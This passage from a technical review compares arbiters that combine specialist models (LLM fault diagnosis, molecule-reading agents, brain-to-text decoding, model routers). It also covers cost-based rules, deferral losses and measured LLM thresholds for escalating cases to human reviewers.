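The classifier's diagnosis raised the LLMs' accuracy by 12.8 points (95% confidence interval 9.7 to 15.9). But the combined system was 5.9 points less accurate than the classifier alone (interval 0.7 to 12.0), so a plant that already had the classifier would have got worse diagnoses by adding an LLM.

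A *missed correction* occurs when one source is right but the system keeps the other source's wrong answer. A *harmful acceptance* occurs when the system replaces an initially right answer with another source's wrong one. The LLM made 140 missed corrections in the 295 pairs where only the classifier was right, and 15 harmful acceptances in the 99 pairs where only the LLM was right.

Always trusting the classifier would give 875 right answers out of 1,050. The LLMs lost 149 of those, through the 140 missed corrections and 9 cases where both sources had been right. They gained 87, of which 84 were right answers of their own that they kept and 3 were answers that neither source had given at first. The net loss is 62 answers, or 5.9 points. Preventing every harmful acceptance would have recovered only 15 answers and raised the system to 78.9%, so safeguards that only stop an LLM from copying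 bad advice would not have brought it up to the classifier's accuracy.

### Separating advice from chance

Kim's repeat calls send the first prompt again unchanged to measure how often an LLM changes its answer without any advice. Suppose an LLM answers 100 cases correctly at first. If it gets 8 of them wrong on the repeat and 20 wrong after reading bad advice, the advice accounts for only 12 of the 20 errors.

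In the chemical-plant test, this correction hardly changes the result. On the 99 pairs where only the LLM was right, the repeat call never gave the classifier's wrong diagnosis, but the final call gave it 14 times. In a small check on data from a real semiconductor wafer etcher, three LLMs made 23 correct diagnoses. Deliberately wrong advice overturned six of these, but the repeat call overturned none of the six.

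The missed corrections are harder to explain. The prompt described the classifier's diagnosis as a prior that was "not itself physical evidence", and Kim acknowledges that this wording may have led the LLMs to discount the diagnosis. The prompt also omitted the classifier's accuracy. An engineer who knew the classifier was right five times out of six would probably have overruled it less often. None of Kim's follow-up tests included this track record, so it is unclear how much it would help.

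### Differences between models

The averages hide very different ways of treating the classifier:

| LLM | Accuracy alone | Final accuracy | Corrections accepted | Own right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 83.3% | 83.3% | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.7% | 82.0% | 9 of 25 | 15 of 15 |
| Kimi K3 | 62.7% | 74.7% | 22 of 46 | 13 of 15 |
| Qwen 3.8 | 62.0% | 68.0% | 9 of 47 | 15 of 15 |
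| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 60.7% | 78.0% | 29 of 46 | 8 of 12 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.7% | 72.0% | 30 of 58 | 15 of 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 52.7% | 84.0% | 56 of 58 | 3 of 12 |

Sonnet 5 was the weakest diagnostician but finished with the highest score, because it nearly always adopted the classifier's answer. It beat the classifier by one run out of 150. Opus 5.5 was the strongest diagnostician and accepted no corrections. Neither model did much arbitration, and no model did well on both of the last two columns.

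Kim then told the LLMs to arbitrate by judging which diagnosis the evidence supported better, warning them that both sources could be wrong and that they shouldn't automatically defer to either. Harmful acceptances fell from 15 to 6, but missed corrections rose from 140 to 161, and accuracy fell from 77.4% to 76.1%, a change small enough to be chance. Adding a reminder of the LLM's own earlier diagnosis eliminated harmful acceptances but raised missed corrections to 215 and lowered accuracy to 72.2%. Sonnet 5's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 79.3% with the instruction and to 65.3% with the reminder added. The reminder always came just before the request for a decision, so its position in the prompt may have contributed to the effect.

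Other changes made little difference. With a different classifier that scored 84.0% alone, the combined system reached 78.2%. At a higher reasoning setting, the accuracy of four of the LLMs rose by 5.2 points when they worked alone, but by only 2.2 points when they read the classifier's diagnosis first, and the interval for that smaller gain included zero. A model that improves as a specialist therefore doesn't necessarily improve as an arbiter.

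### What the overall score leaves out

The classifier diagnosed a fault in 14 of the 25 normal runs, a false-alarm rate of 56%. The rate was 4.6% for the LLMs alone and 9.7% for the combined system. Of the 99 pairs where only the LLM was right, 94 came from normal runs. An operator who cared mainly about false alarms might prefer the combined system despite its lower accuracy, but 25 normal runs are a small sample for making that choice.

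This pattern may also give a trained selector the recognisable group of cases that it needs. But a real arbiter doesn't have a label showing that a run is normal. It has only the LLM's diagnosis of normal operation and the classifier's diagnosis of a fault, and the same disagreement arises when the fault is real and the LLM has missed it. Kim tested prompts rather than trained selectors, so the study doesn't show whether a trained selector could have used the pattern.

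The 9.4-point oracle gap may also be unrepresentative of other classifiers, because Kim selected the classifier using rules that required enough errors and enough disagreement with the LLMs. Kim applied these rules to two candidates on separate development runs. The rules were reasonable, since a nearly perfect classifier would leave almost nothing to arbitrate.

### Bearing recordings: mostly inconclusive

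Kim ran similar comparisons on three public collections of bearing recordings. In the collection from Case Western Reserve University, the two classifiers were right on 92% and 96% of 72 cases. Kim tested each classifier with seven LLMs and two ways of presenting the evidence, and all 28 combinations scored below the better source. The classifiers made only six and three errors, so the LLMs had very little room to improve.

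The other two collections, Paderborn and XJTU-SY, produced 22 comparisons with enough errors to analyse. The combined system was clearly worse than the better source in three and clearly better in one. In the other 18, the 95% interval for the difference included zero. The differences ranged from 25 points below the better source to 16 above. The intervals are wide because the recordings come from only 29 physical bearings in Paderborn and 11 in XJTU-SY. About one of 22 comparisons would look significant by chance at the 95% level, so the one clear improvement is weak evidence. The bearing results are consistent with the chemical-plant result but would not establish it on their own.

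### Molecule drawings: much better than any reader

Chauvin and Jager started with three programs, or readers, that were about equally accurate. They tested the readers on 1,000 molecules drawn in real documents and counted an answer as right only if the whole structure matched.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Three readers, each alone | 42.4%, 43.4%, 46.0% |
| Answer given by at least two readers | 45.9% |
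| Most common answer, or the best reader's if all differ | 52.7% |
| Agents using Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.7% |
| Agents using Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% |
| Selector oracle | 60.8% |

With Opus 4.8, the agents got 189 molecules right that the best reader had got wrong, and got 30 wrong that it had got right. This 15.9-point gain and the 9.2-point lead over voting are both far too large to be chance. The 1.1-point lead over the oracle could easily be chance, since its interval runs from −1.2 to 3.4.

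Four agents share the work. One describes the picture, including its rings, atoms and chemical groups. Another uses chemistry software to compare each candidate structure with that description. A third may propose a correction, but only to fix a specific defect. The fourth decides. All four write to a shared record that nobody can edit afterwards.

A persuasive argument can support a wrong structure, so the system also has checks that can block a change regardless of the discussion. The redrawing check applies to structures that the readers agree on and to every correction the third agent proposes, and the system discards a correction if its drawing doesn't match the original image. The checks seem to have been useful with Opus 4.8, which proposed more changes than Sonnet 4.6. Opus agents proposed fixes for 423 molecules and Sonnet agents for 120, but the final answer differed from the starting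 candidate on 278 molecules with Opus and 253 with Sonnet. The checks rejected most of the additional proposals.

The average combines a subgroup where the agents did better than the oracle with one where they did worse. The subgroups differ in stereochemistry, the arrangement of a molecule's atoms in space.

| Molecules | Number | Best reader | Voting | Agents with Opus 4.8 | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
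| Without stereochemistry | 661 | 51.6% | 59.2% | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| With stereochemistry | 339 | 35.1% | 40.1% | 44.5% | 49.0% |

On molecules without stereochemistry, the agents found 51 structures that no reader had proposed and got 25 wrong that some reader had right. On molecules with stereochemistry, they found 25 and got 40 wrong. This may be because swapping a solid wedge for a dashed one changes the molecule but barely changes the picture, so redrawing is a weaker check. Opus 4.8 made more purely stereochemical errors than Sonnet 4.6 (100 versus 84) but fewer errors in the basic skeleton.

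Both subgroup results are tentative. Chauvin and Jager chose the split after seeing the overall result, and the 3.9-point lead over the oracle is no longer statistically significant after a strict correction for the 27 tests they ran. The 4.4-point shortfall could be chance even without correction. But the agents beat the best reader and the vote in both groups.

Arbitration couldn't help with one type of molecule. In 163 drawings, part of the molecule was a placeholder that stands for several possible groups. The readers almost never wrote a placeholder, so at least one reader was right on only 3.7% of these drawings. The agents were right on 1.2% with Opus 4.8 and on none with Sonnet 4.6. Adding a reader that can handle placeholders would probably help more here than improving the arbiter.

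### Brain recordings: better, with a caveat

*MAS-BIT* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns brain activity into text. Implanted electrodes record two participants, T12 and T15, as they try to speak sentences. One specialist interprets the neural signals directly, and the other works from estimated probabilities of speech sounds. The arbiter receives both drafts and the neural signals, then writes the final sentence. All three use the same language model with separately trained additions.

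| Participant | Sentences | Neural specialist right | Speech-sound specialist right | Arbiter right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T12 | 880 | 477 | 492 | 570 |
| T15 | 1,426 | 1,078 | 1,059 | 1,189 |

The arbiter beat the better specialist by about 9 points for T12 and 8 for T15. These figures may overstate its advantage, because they come from the same validation recordings the researchers used to choose which saved version of the system to keep. They kept the version with the fewest word errors on those recordings. The arbiter and the two specialists were also trained together, so the figures don't show how much an arbiter would add to finished specialists. A specialist trained to work alone might have scored higher.

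A separate set of hidden test sentences gives a fairer comparison. The full system got 6.9% of those words wrong for T12, and 3.6% and 3.9% on two sets for T15. A reasonable alternative is a single model that receives both kinds of input, but its word error rate was 2.5 to 3.1 percentage points higher. The full system still did better when the single model had as many trainable parameters as the three roles together.

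Having different specialists explains little of that advantage. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the speech-sound specialist with a second neural one, the word error rate rose by only 0.05 to 0.30 points. In another version, one model wrote a draft, another refined it and a third produced the final text. Its error rate was 0.23 to 0.85 points higher than the full system's. Most of the benefit seems to come from writing drafts and then revising them against the recording.

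The arbiter also receives more than two finished sentences. At each position in a draft, it gets a probability-weighted blend of up to 16 possible tokens. Passing it only the chosen text increased word errors by 0.23 to 0.58 points. A specialist's second choice can evidently be useful even when its first choice is wrong, and an arbiter that sees only final answers doesn't get that information.

### Routers: small gains at best

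Routers choose before any model has answered, and their results are more uniform. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten routing methods on 21 datasets and 33 models. Among the large models, GPT-5 was the best single choice. The top routers were up to 4% more accurate than GPT-5 in relative terms, but several were less accurate. OpenRouter's commercial router did worst, at 24.7% below GPT-5, although it chose from a different and larger set of models. Routers did better at saving money, and one matched GPT-5's accuracy at 31.7% lower cost, which an arbiter that runs every model could not do.

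When choosing among 20 small models, the leading routers performed much like a fixed table that lists the best model for each dataset. They could tell a mathematics question from a programming question, but were poor at spotting questions within a subject that called for a different model than usual. On questions that at most three of the 20 models answered correctly, two leading routers picked one of those models only 24.6% and 23.2% of the time.

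Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, found the same pattern with 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. The best version on each benchmark scored 10.6 to 29.4 points below the oracle, and the top five methods differed by an average of 0.22 points. One of the leaders looked up similar past questions and picked the model that had done best on them. Leading routers could choose different models on up to 70% of questions and still score almost the same, because each gained about as many right answers from those different choices as it lost.

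Increasing the training set from 23,000 to 302,000 questions, using a larger model to represent the questions, and training that model specifically for routing together raised the routers' accuracy by an average of only 1.24 points. They were still 13.3 points below the oracle. Random variation in the models' answers can inflate such a gap, but about 93% of it remained after scoring each model by the majority of ten attempts.

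Lu and colleagues conclude that the question alone may not be enough to predict which model will get it right, and suggest showing routers part of each model's attempt. An arbiter already sees complete answers, which may explain why the molecule agents came so much closer to the oracle than any router did. But Kim's LLMs also saw the classifier's answer and still did worse than the classifier. The studies use different tasks and models, so comparing them can't establish how much seeing the answers helps. Shihab and colleagues tested both methods on the same school science questions, and a checker that read the answers beat the best router by only 0.6 points.

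### Do equal specialists make the difference?

A system can beat its best specialist more easily if no specialist is much better than the others. Maryanskyy and colleagues' break-even threshold is the fraction of the distance from random to perfect choice that a selector must cover to match the best specialist. It is about 0.5 for Kim's classifier and LLMs, but only 0.12 for the three molecule readers and 0.1 or less for the brain-to-text specialists. Kim's LLMs covered about 0.18 of that distance, which was far too little in the chemical plant but would have been just enough to beat the best molecule reader.

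A system can beat its best specialist more easily when its specialists are equally accurate, but a gain isn't guaranteed. In Kim's test, Opus 5.5 and the classifier were each right on 125 of 150 runs, including 15 that the other got wrong. A perfect arbiter would have scored 140. Opus 5.5 kept its own answer every time it could have accepted a correction from the classifier, and finished with 125.

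Kim's bearing tests varied the balance between sources while keeping the task and the LLMs fixed, because each collection had a stronger and a weaker classifier. Their accuracies were 72.4% and 43.7% on Paderborn, and 90.9% and 76.1% on XJTU-SY. These tests don't settle whether balance matters, because the stronger XJTU-SY classifier made too few errors to analyse and the Paderborn intervals included zero with either classifier. Chauvin and Jager expect their system to behave differently with one dominant reader but didn't test it. This could be tested fairly easily by replacing a weak reader with a strong one and changing nothing else.

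### Does it help to write new answers?

The published counts make it possible to separate an arbiter's successes where every specialist had failed from its other right answers:

| Task | Cases | Best specialist right | Arbiter right where some specialist was | Arbiter right where none was | Selector oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical plant | 1,050 | 875 | 810 | 3 | 974 |
| Molecules, Opus 4.8 | 1,000 | 460 | 543 | 76 | 608 |
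| Brain recordings, T12 | 880 | 492 | 539 | 31 | 575 |
| Brain recordings, T15 | 1,426 | 1,078 | 1,140 | 49 | 1,164 |

In the last three rows, the arbiter would still have beaten the best specialist if every answer that no specialist had proposed counted as wrong. New answers therefore explain only part of the gain, a little under half for the molecules. They explain most of the agents' lead over voting, which got 527 molecules right. The agents led by 92 molecules, but would have led by only 16 without their new structures. The figure of 16 may slightly understate their lead without new structures, because they probably lost some right answers when they tried to build something better and failed.

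Kim's LLMs were also free to give a diagnosis that neither source had made, but they were right in only 3 of the 76 cases where both sources were wrong. This freedom is useful only if the arbiter can work out the right answer. No study tested its effect directly by comparing otherwise identical arbiters with and without it.

### Does it help to check the input?

Having the input isn't enough, since Kim's LLMs saw the plant data again when they made their final diagnosis. The molecule system also had a specific test that a wrong structure could fail. Chauvin and Jager could switch each gate off separately but didn't report the effect of doing so, so their results don't show how much the redrawing contributed.

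Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence that an arbiter benefits from seeing the neural signals as well as the drafts. When they retrained the system with an arbiter that received only the drafts, word errors on the hidden test sentences rose by 1.3 to 1.6 points, several times the effect of replacing the speech-sound specialist. They also removed the neural signals from the finished system without retraining it. The arbiter had previously got 80 sentences right when both drafts were wrong, and it now got only 6 of those right. This second test is less informative because the arbiter had learned to rely on the signals, and without them its performance for T15 dropped across the board, with more than half the words wrong.

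Kim's bearing experiments suggest that the form of the input matters too. One version of the evidence gave a general summary of the vibration, and another added the frequencies that each kind of damage should produce and the signal strength near them. On recordings that an LLM diagnosed correctly from both versions, Kim told it that an engineer suspected something else. This false advice overturned an average of 34.1% of diagnoses with the general summary and 9.5% with the added frequencies, after subtracting the changes seen in repeat calls. An LLM seems better able to keep a correct diagnosis when it can compare the signal with the expected frequencies.

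That experiment measured resistance to bad advice, but the LLMs' larger problem in the chemical plant was rejecting good advice. Regrouping the plant data by subsystem, without adding information, didn't reduce harmful switching. In the XJTU-SY collection, the fuller bearing evidence also raised the share of healthy bearings that LLMs called damaged from 26.1% to 87.5%, while overall accuracy barely changed.

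### Or is the arbiter simply a better specialist?

Another possible explanation for the molecule result is that the LLM behind the agents reads drawings better than any of the readers. Chauvin and Jager never tested the LLM on the images without the readers' answers, but they did remove one reader at a time on 300 molecules. With Sonnet 4.6, this reduced accuracy by 1.7 to 5.7 points, so the readers were clearly contributing. With Opus 4.8, accuracy fell by only 0.7 to 1.3 points, and none of those losses was distinguishable from zero, so the stronger LLM may have been doing more of the reading itself.

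If Opus 4.8 could score close to 61.9% alone, the result would be weak evidence that arbitration helps, and the three readers would be an unnecessary expense. Kim's study avoids this ambiguity by measuring the LLMs alone, and *MAS-BIT* reduces it by including a single model with both kinds of input. An engineer testing an arbiter that can write its own answers should also run the arbiter's underlying model alone on the same cases, and use that model as the baseline if it beats every specialist.

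## When should the arbiter pass a case to a human?

An arbiter should pass a case to a human when the harm from acting on the best candidate answer would, on average, outweigh the value of the human's time. The decision depends on how much harm a wrong action would do, how valuable the human's time is, and how likely the chosen answer is to be right. An organisation can usually estimate the first two. The probability is much harder to get, and most of the methods below either estimate it or try to do without it.

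### The cost rule

Let c_w be the cost of acting on a wrong answer and c_l the cost of a human review, including any delay. Acting on a right answer costs nothing. If the chosen answer is right with probability *p*, acting costs (1 − *p*) × c_w on average. If the human is always right, escalating costs c_l. Acting is therefore cheaper when (1 − *p*) × c_w is less than c_l, which rearranges to

*p* > 1 − c_l / c_w

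If an error costs 10 and a review costs 1, the arbiter should pass a case to a human when its estimated probability of being correct is below 0.90. This is Chow's rejection rule with the two costs written out. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that this threshold gives the lowest expected cost if the probability estimates are accurate.

Humans make mistakes too. If the human is right with probability *h*, an escalated case costs c_l for the review plus (1 − *h*) × c_w for the errors that get through. The condition for acting becomes

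*p* > *h* − c_l / c_w

With a human who is right 95% of the time, the threshold falls from 0.90 to 0.85. These are the average costs for three cases:

| Probability that the answer is right | Cost of acting | Cost of asking a perfect human | Cost of asking a human who is right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 0.88 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 0.80 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

In the middle row, the arbiter should ask a perfect human but not the fallible one. The value of *h* has to come from the cases the arbiter would escalate, which are probably harder than average. If the human were right on only 80% of those, the threshold would drop to 0.70.

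A biased estimate of *p* moves the effective threshold without anyone noticing. Suppose the human is perfect and the arbiter overestimates every probability by 0.08. It then acts whenever the true probability is above 0.82, and a case at 0.83 costs 1.7 on average instead of the 1 that escalating would cost. An arbiter that underestimates the probabilities wastes human time by escalating too often. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the expected cost rises with the size of the bias in either direction.

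The rule also suggests when it is worth mixing AI and human decisions. If a review costs nearly as much as an error, the arbiter should almost never escalate, and if a review is almost free, it should escalate nearly everything. In *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing*, Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in simulations of a related problem, checking whether enough of an AI system's outputs meet a standard. Combining AI and human judgments saved up to 36% compared with the cheaper of the two alone, and the savings were largest when the price of human review was neither very low nor very high.

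### The deferral loss for several specialists

Research on *learning to defer* extends the cost rule to several possible recipients of a case. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (Mao, 2025) treats declining to answer, as in Chow's rule, as the special case of one recipient with a fixed penalty. In deferral, the penalty also depends on whether the recipient gets that case right. This literature calls any possible recipient an "expert", so here both the specialists and the human reviewer count as experts.

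When the specialists are already trained and only the choice remains to be learned, the loss on a case with input *x* and correct answer *y* is

L = c_1(*x*, *y*) × I_1 + c_2(*x*, *y*) × I_2 + … + c_n(*x*, *y*) × I_n

where I_j is 1 if the arbiter chooses expert *j* and 0 otherwise. Only one I_j is ever 1, so the loss is simply the cost of the chosen expert. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, suggest a cost with two parts: an amount that applies if the expert is wrong, and a fixed fee for using that expert. With the numbers above, a specialist that has already run costs 10 if wrong and nothing if right. The human costs 11 if wrong and 1 if right.

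Across cases that look the same to the arbiter, choosing a specialist with probability *p* of being right gives an average loss of 10 × (1 − *p*), and choosing a human with probability *h* of being right gives 1 + 10 × (1 − *h*). To minimise its expected loss, the arbiter finds the specialist with the highest *p* and applies the cost rule to it. The formula also works for a second human, such as a senior engineer who is more accurate but charges a higher fee.

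### Training on a substitute loss

Training usually adjusts a model's parameters in small steps, each in a direction that lowers the loss. The deferral loss rarely indicates that direction because it depends only on which expert gets the highest score. A small step usually leaves the loss unchanged, and when a step changes which expert that is, the loss jumps.

Engineers therefore train on a *surrogate loss*, a smooth function that stands in for the real loss. Mao, Mohri and Zhong first rewrite the deferral loss as a set of penalties, one for not choosing each expert. Each penalty's weight is one minus that expert's cost, on a scale where the highest cost is 1, so passing over a cheap and correct expert carries the largest penalty. They then replace each all-or-nothing penalty with a smooth one, such as the logistic loss used to train ordinary classifiers.

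A surrogate is useful only if lowering it also lowers the real loss. Researchers prove three main kinds of guarantee about this:

- *Bayes-consistency* means that getting the surrogate as low as any function could get it also gets the deferral loss as low as possible. This is a statement about the limit of training, and about all possible functions instead of the particular network in use.
- *Realizable consistency* applies to a chosen family of models, such as networks of one design. If some model in the family makes no costly choice on any case, then the model that minimises the surrogate makes none either.
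- A *consistency bound* also applies to a chosen family. It limits how far the deferral loss can be from its best value when the surrogate is a given distance from its own best value.

The bounds can be loose. For the 2023 surrogate with logistic penalties and three experts, the bound is at best about 5.7 times the square root of the surrogate's distance from its best value. If training brings the surrogate within 0.01 of its best value, the deferral loss is guaranteed to be within 0.57 of its own best value, which is a weak guarantee on a scale from 0 to 1. To lower the bound to 0.06, training has to bring the surrogate within 0.0001.

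Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) give a surrogate for already-trained specialists that has all three guarantees. But when there are more than two experts and costs only count errors, their proofs assume that at most one expert is right on any case, which is rarely true of an arbiter's cases. In Kim's chemical plant, the classifier and the LLM were both right more than half the time. With a reliable human reviewer, at least two experts would be right on nearly every case that any specialist gets right. Realizable consistency also requires every case to have a choice that costs nothing, so it can't apply where some cases need a paid human.

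The surrogate may still work when its assumptions fail. On four image collections, systems using it were 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points more accurate than systems using the same researchers' earlier surrogate for trained specialists. But these guarantees are little reason to prefer it for a typical arbiter.

### When more experts make training worse

A surrogate can have the right minimum and still train badly. In *When More Experts Hurt*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained systems that learn a classifier and a deferral rule together, using standard surrogates with consistency guarantees. Adding an expert can't hurt a perfect chooser, because it can ignore that expert. Yet on ImageNet photographs, going from 4 to 20 simulated experts, each of which knew five dog breeds best, raised the system's error from 42.7% to 48.0% with one surrogate and from 45.8% to 66.6% with another. Error also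 rose with real human experts. On one image collection, going from two people to eight raised it from 1.3% to 3.4% with the first surrogate.

This happens because these surrogates make the possible answers and the experts share one total probability. If the right answer has a probability of 0.90 and its closest rival 0.05, adding ten experts who are each right 80% of the time makes training divide both figures by nine, giving 0.10 and 0.006. The classifier then has a much smaller gap to learn from.

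Liu and colleagues' remedy credits only one correct expert per case, which stopped the dog experts from raising the error. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* that this remedy also lowers the scores of all the other correct experts, so the system can stop using a specialist that is valuable only on rare cases. They propose separately estimating each expert's probability of being right.

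For an arbiter, separate estimates are probably the most practical choice. The trained selector described earlier produces them, and they supply the *p* in the cost rule. If the cost of an error or a review changes, engineers can move the threshold without retraining. Some other surrogates, including one from the 2025 paper by Mao and colleagues, can learn which expert to choose without learning how likely that expert is to be right. Liu and colleagues found damage to a classifier that learns alongside the deferral rule. They didn't test an arbiter over finished specialists, which has no such classifier.

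### What thresholds do language models use?

An LLM acting as an arbiter often reads the case and decides whether to act without an explicit threshold. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured the implicit thresholds that eight LLMs use when they aren't given one.

Their questions came from records of human decisions: whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender approved a loan, whether readers found a comment toxic, and which of two films a user preferred. Each prompt also included a simple statistical rule and its accuracy on similar cases, such as that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. The model made a prediction, then chose to implement it or escalate. The researchers fitted a line to each model's escalation rate at different levels of accuracy. They call the accuracy at which this line crosses 50% the model's implicit threshold.

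The last column below applies the cost rule in reverse. It shows the ratio of error cost to human review cost at which the threshold would be right.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost ratio that it would suit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | None |

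A threshold over 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half of its cases even if its predictions were perfect. The prompts gave no costs, so no threshold in the table is wrong in itself. But if a company replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini, its arbiter would start acting on many cases that it used to escalate. The larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, but the larger GPT model was less cautious, so size did not predict caution. These models are older or smaller than the leading ones of late 2026, so the wide spread in thresholds matters more than the exact figures.

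The models also misjudged their own accuracy. The researchers removed the sentence about the statistical rule, then compared each model's escalation rate with the earlier results to infer the accuracy its behaviour implied. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case. Averages could hide these errors. GPT-5-mini's implied accuracy was 80% overall, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but on particular types of case it was up to 38 points too low or 27 points too high.

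Telling a model the costs helped most when it also had room to reason. In this test, an error cost four times as much as a review, so the right threshold was 75%. The figures show how often each model made the choice that the cost rule prescribes:

| Set-up | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
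| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of the calculation. Each example showed how to take the accuracy from the prompt, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio, and compare the result with the cost of a review. The examples covered hotels, loans and comments, with six cost ratios. The model made the right choice on every film question, although it had seen none in training.

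The model's arithmetic carried over to the new subject, but fine-tuning had not taught it to judge its own reliability. When the researchers removed the accuracy figure, its score fell to about 84% even on hotels and loans, two subjects it had trained on. It still calculated correctly, but with an invented accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. At a cost ratio of four, where the decision is most sensitive to that number, it was right only 48% to 68% of the time. An engineer who already has a good accuracy estimate from a labelled library can do the arithmetic in one line of ordinary code, so the LLM need not make the decision.

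### Abstaining when the evidence is thin

An estimate of *p* may rest on very few cases. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) describes an arbiter for donated kidneys that acts only when the uncertainty in its estimate couldn't change the decision.

In 2023, nearly 30% of the kidneys recovered from deceased donors in the United States were never transplanted. Coordinators offer each kidney to patients in a fixed order of priority, and if many patients' doctors refuse it, the kidney may deteriorate before anyone accepts it. Coordinators can leave the order to place a kidney faster, but this is unfair to the patients they skip. The system predicts whether someone will accept a kidney within the first 100 offers, and recommends leaving the order if that is unlikely.

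Pollack and colleagues assign a penalty of 1 to keeping a hard-to-place kidney in the normal order and 0.5 to departing from the order needlessly. If *p* is the probability of early acceptance, the average penalty is 1 − *p* for keeping the order and 0.5 × *p* for departing from it. The two are equal at *p* = 2/3.

The system assesses each kidney with two models, a decision tree and a set of 80 if-then rules from a larger collection of trees. Each rule has a 99% confidence interval for the probability of early acceptance, calculated from past kidneys that match the rule. A model *certifies* an action if its whole interval lies on one side of 2/3, and abstains otherwise. For example, the tree's interval for one group of good-quality kidneys was 0.918 to 0.939, so the tree certified keeping the order. For another group, the interval was 0.486 to 0.710, so the tree abstained.

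The researchers compared two ways to combine the models. Under *single certification*, the arbiter acts if at least one model certifies an action and the other doesn't certify the opposite. Under *dual certification*, both must certify the same action. On 21,574 test kidneys, the results were:

| | Single certification | Dual certification |
|---|---|---|
| Decided by the arbiter | 93.5% | 79.4% |
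| Passed on for review | 6.5% | 20.6% |
| Average cost of errors per kidney | 0.1426 | 0.1348 |

The stricter policy has lower error costs but sends three times as many kidneys for review. These error costs leave out the cost of the reviews themselves. The stricter policy reviews 3,060 more kidneys and lowers the total error cost by about 168 units, or 0.055 units per extra review. It is therefore the better policy if a review costs less than about one eighteenth as much as leaving a hard-to-place kidney in the normal order.

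That figure depends on the reviewer, and XGBoost, a more complex statistical model, reviewed the deferred kidneys in place of a human. A transplant coordinator might do better by knowing things that are missing from the data, or might do worse. XGBoost on its own had an average cost of 0.131, lower than that of either policy. Pollack and colleagues accept the higher cost because doctors can read and question the arbiter's rules, which is much harder with XGBoost.

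The single-certification policy also decided some of the hardest cases itself instead of deferring them. XGBoost was right on only about 65% of the kidneys that just one model certified, compared with 70% of those that both policies deferred. An interval can be narrow enough to certify an action even when the probability is close to the threshold, and such decisions will often be wrong.

### What each trigger misses

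Many systems escalate on a simple signal, or trigger, without calculating a probability. Five are common:

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | Cases that the specialists find ambiguous | Confident errors |
| Disagreement | Errors that only some specialists make | Errors that all the specialists share |
| Failed check | Answers that contradict the input | Errors that the check can't detect |
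| Unfamiliar input | Cases unlike the training data | Difficult cases that look ordinary |
| Fixed rule | Every case in a named high-stakes group | Errors outside that group |

*CRC-Router* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared several triggers on chest X-rays. Five image classifiers gave a probability for each of 14 findings, such as fluid around the lungs, and the system accepted or escalated each finding separately. The researchers set each trigger to accept about 91% of findings overall. The table shows the share of all cases in which the system accepted a wrong answer. Infiltration, a hazy area in the lung, had the most errors.

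| Trigger | Average over 14 findings | Infiltration |
|---|---|---|
| None, accept everything | 9.2% | 21.9% |
| Disagreement among the five classifiers | 6.5% | 19.7% |
| Low confidence | 4.5% | 7.4% |
| Combined estimate | 3.9% | 3.5% |

Escalating cases based on disagreement removed hardly any of the errors on infiltration, probably because the classifiers were trained on the same images and made many of the same mistakes. The combined estimate comes from a small neural network that predicts the chance of an error. Its inputs are the average probability, the disagreement, two measures of the classifiers' uncertainty, and how unusual the image looks. The combined estimate may do better partly because it has a separate threshold for each finding, which lets it escalate many cases of infiltration and almost none of hernia.

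Disagreement was more useful as one signal among several. When Li and colleagues removed it from the combined estimate, the share of findings the system could accept at the same error target fell from 91.3% to 88.2%. Removing the measure of unusual images reduced the share less, to 90.0%. Each signal catches some doubtful cases that the others miss. For example, if all five classifiers give a finding a probability of 0.55, they agree perfectly, but their low confidence still shows that the case is doubtful.

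If all five give 0.98 and are wrong, neither confidence nor disagreement will flag the case. Such unanimous errors can make up most of a system's mistakes. In the kidney study, both models certified the same action for 17,121 kidneys, and the recorded outcome contradicted that action for 15% of them. These roughly 2,600 errors were around three fifths of all the errors under single certification. The models certified opposite actions for only 350 kidneys. A trigger based on disagreement couldn't have caught any of the 2,600 errors, though many were unavoidable, since a kidney with an 80% chance of early acceptance will still be refused one time in five.

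Checking answers against the input, such as by redrawing a molecule, can catch some errors that all the specialists agree on. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) describes a system that translates plain-language instructions into formal logic. The system screens each instruction before translating it and scores the result afterwards.

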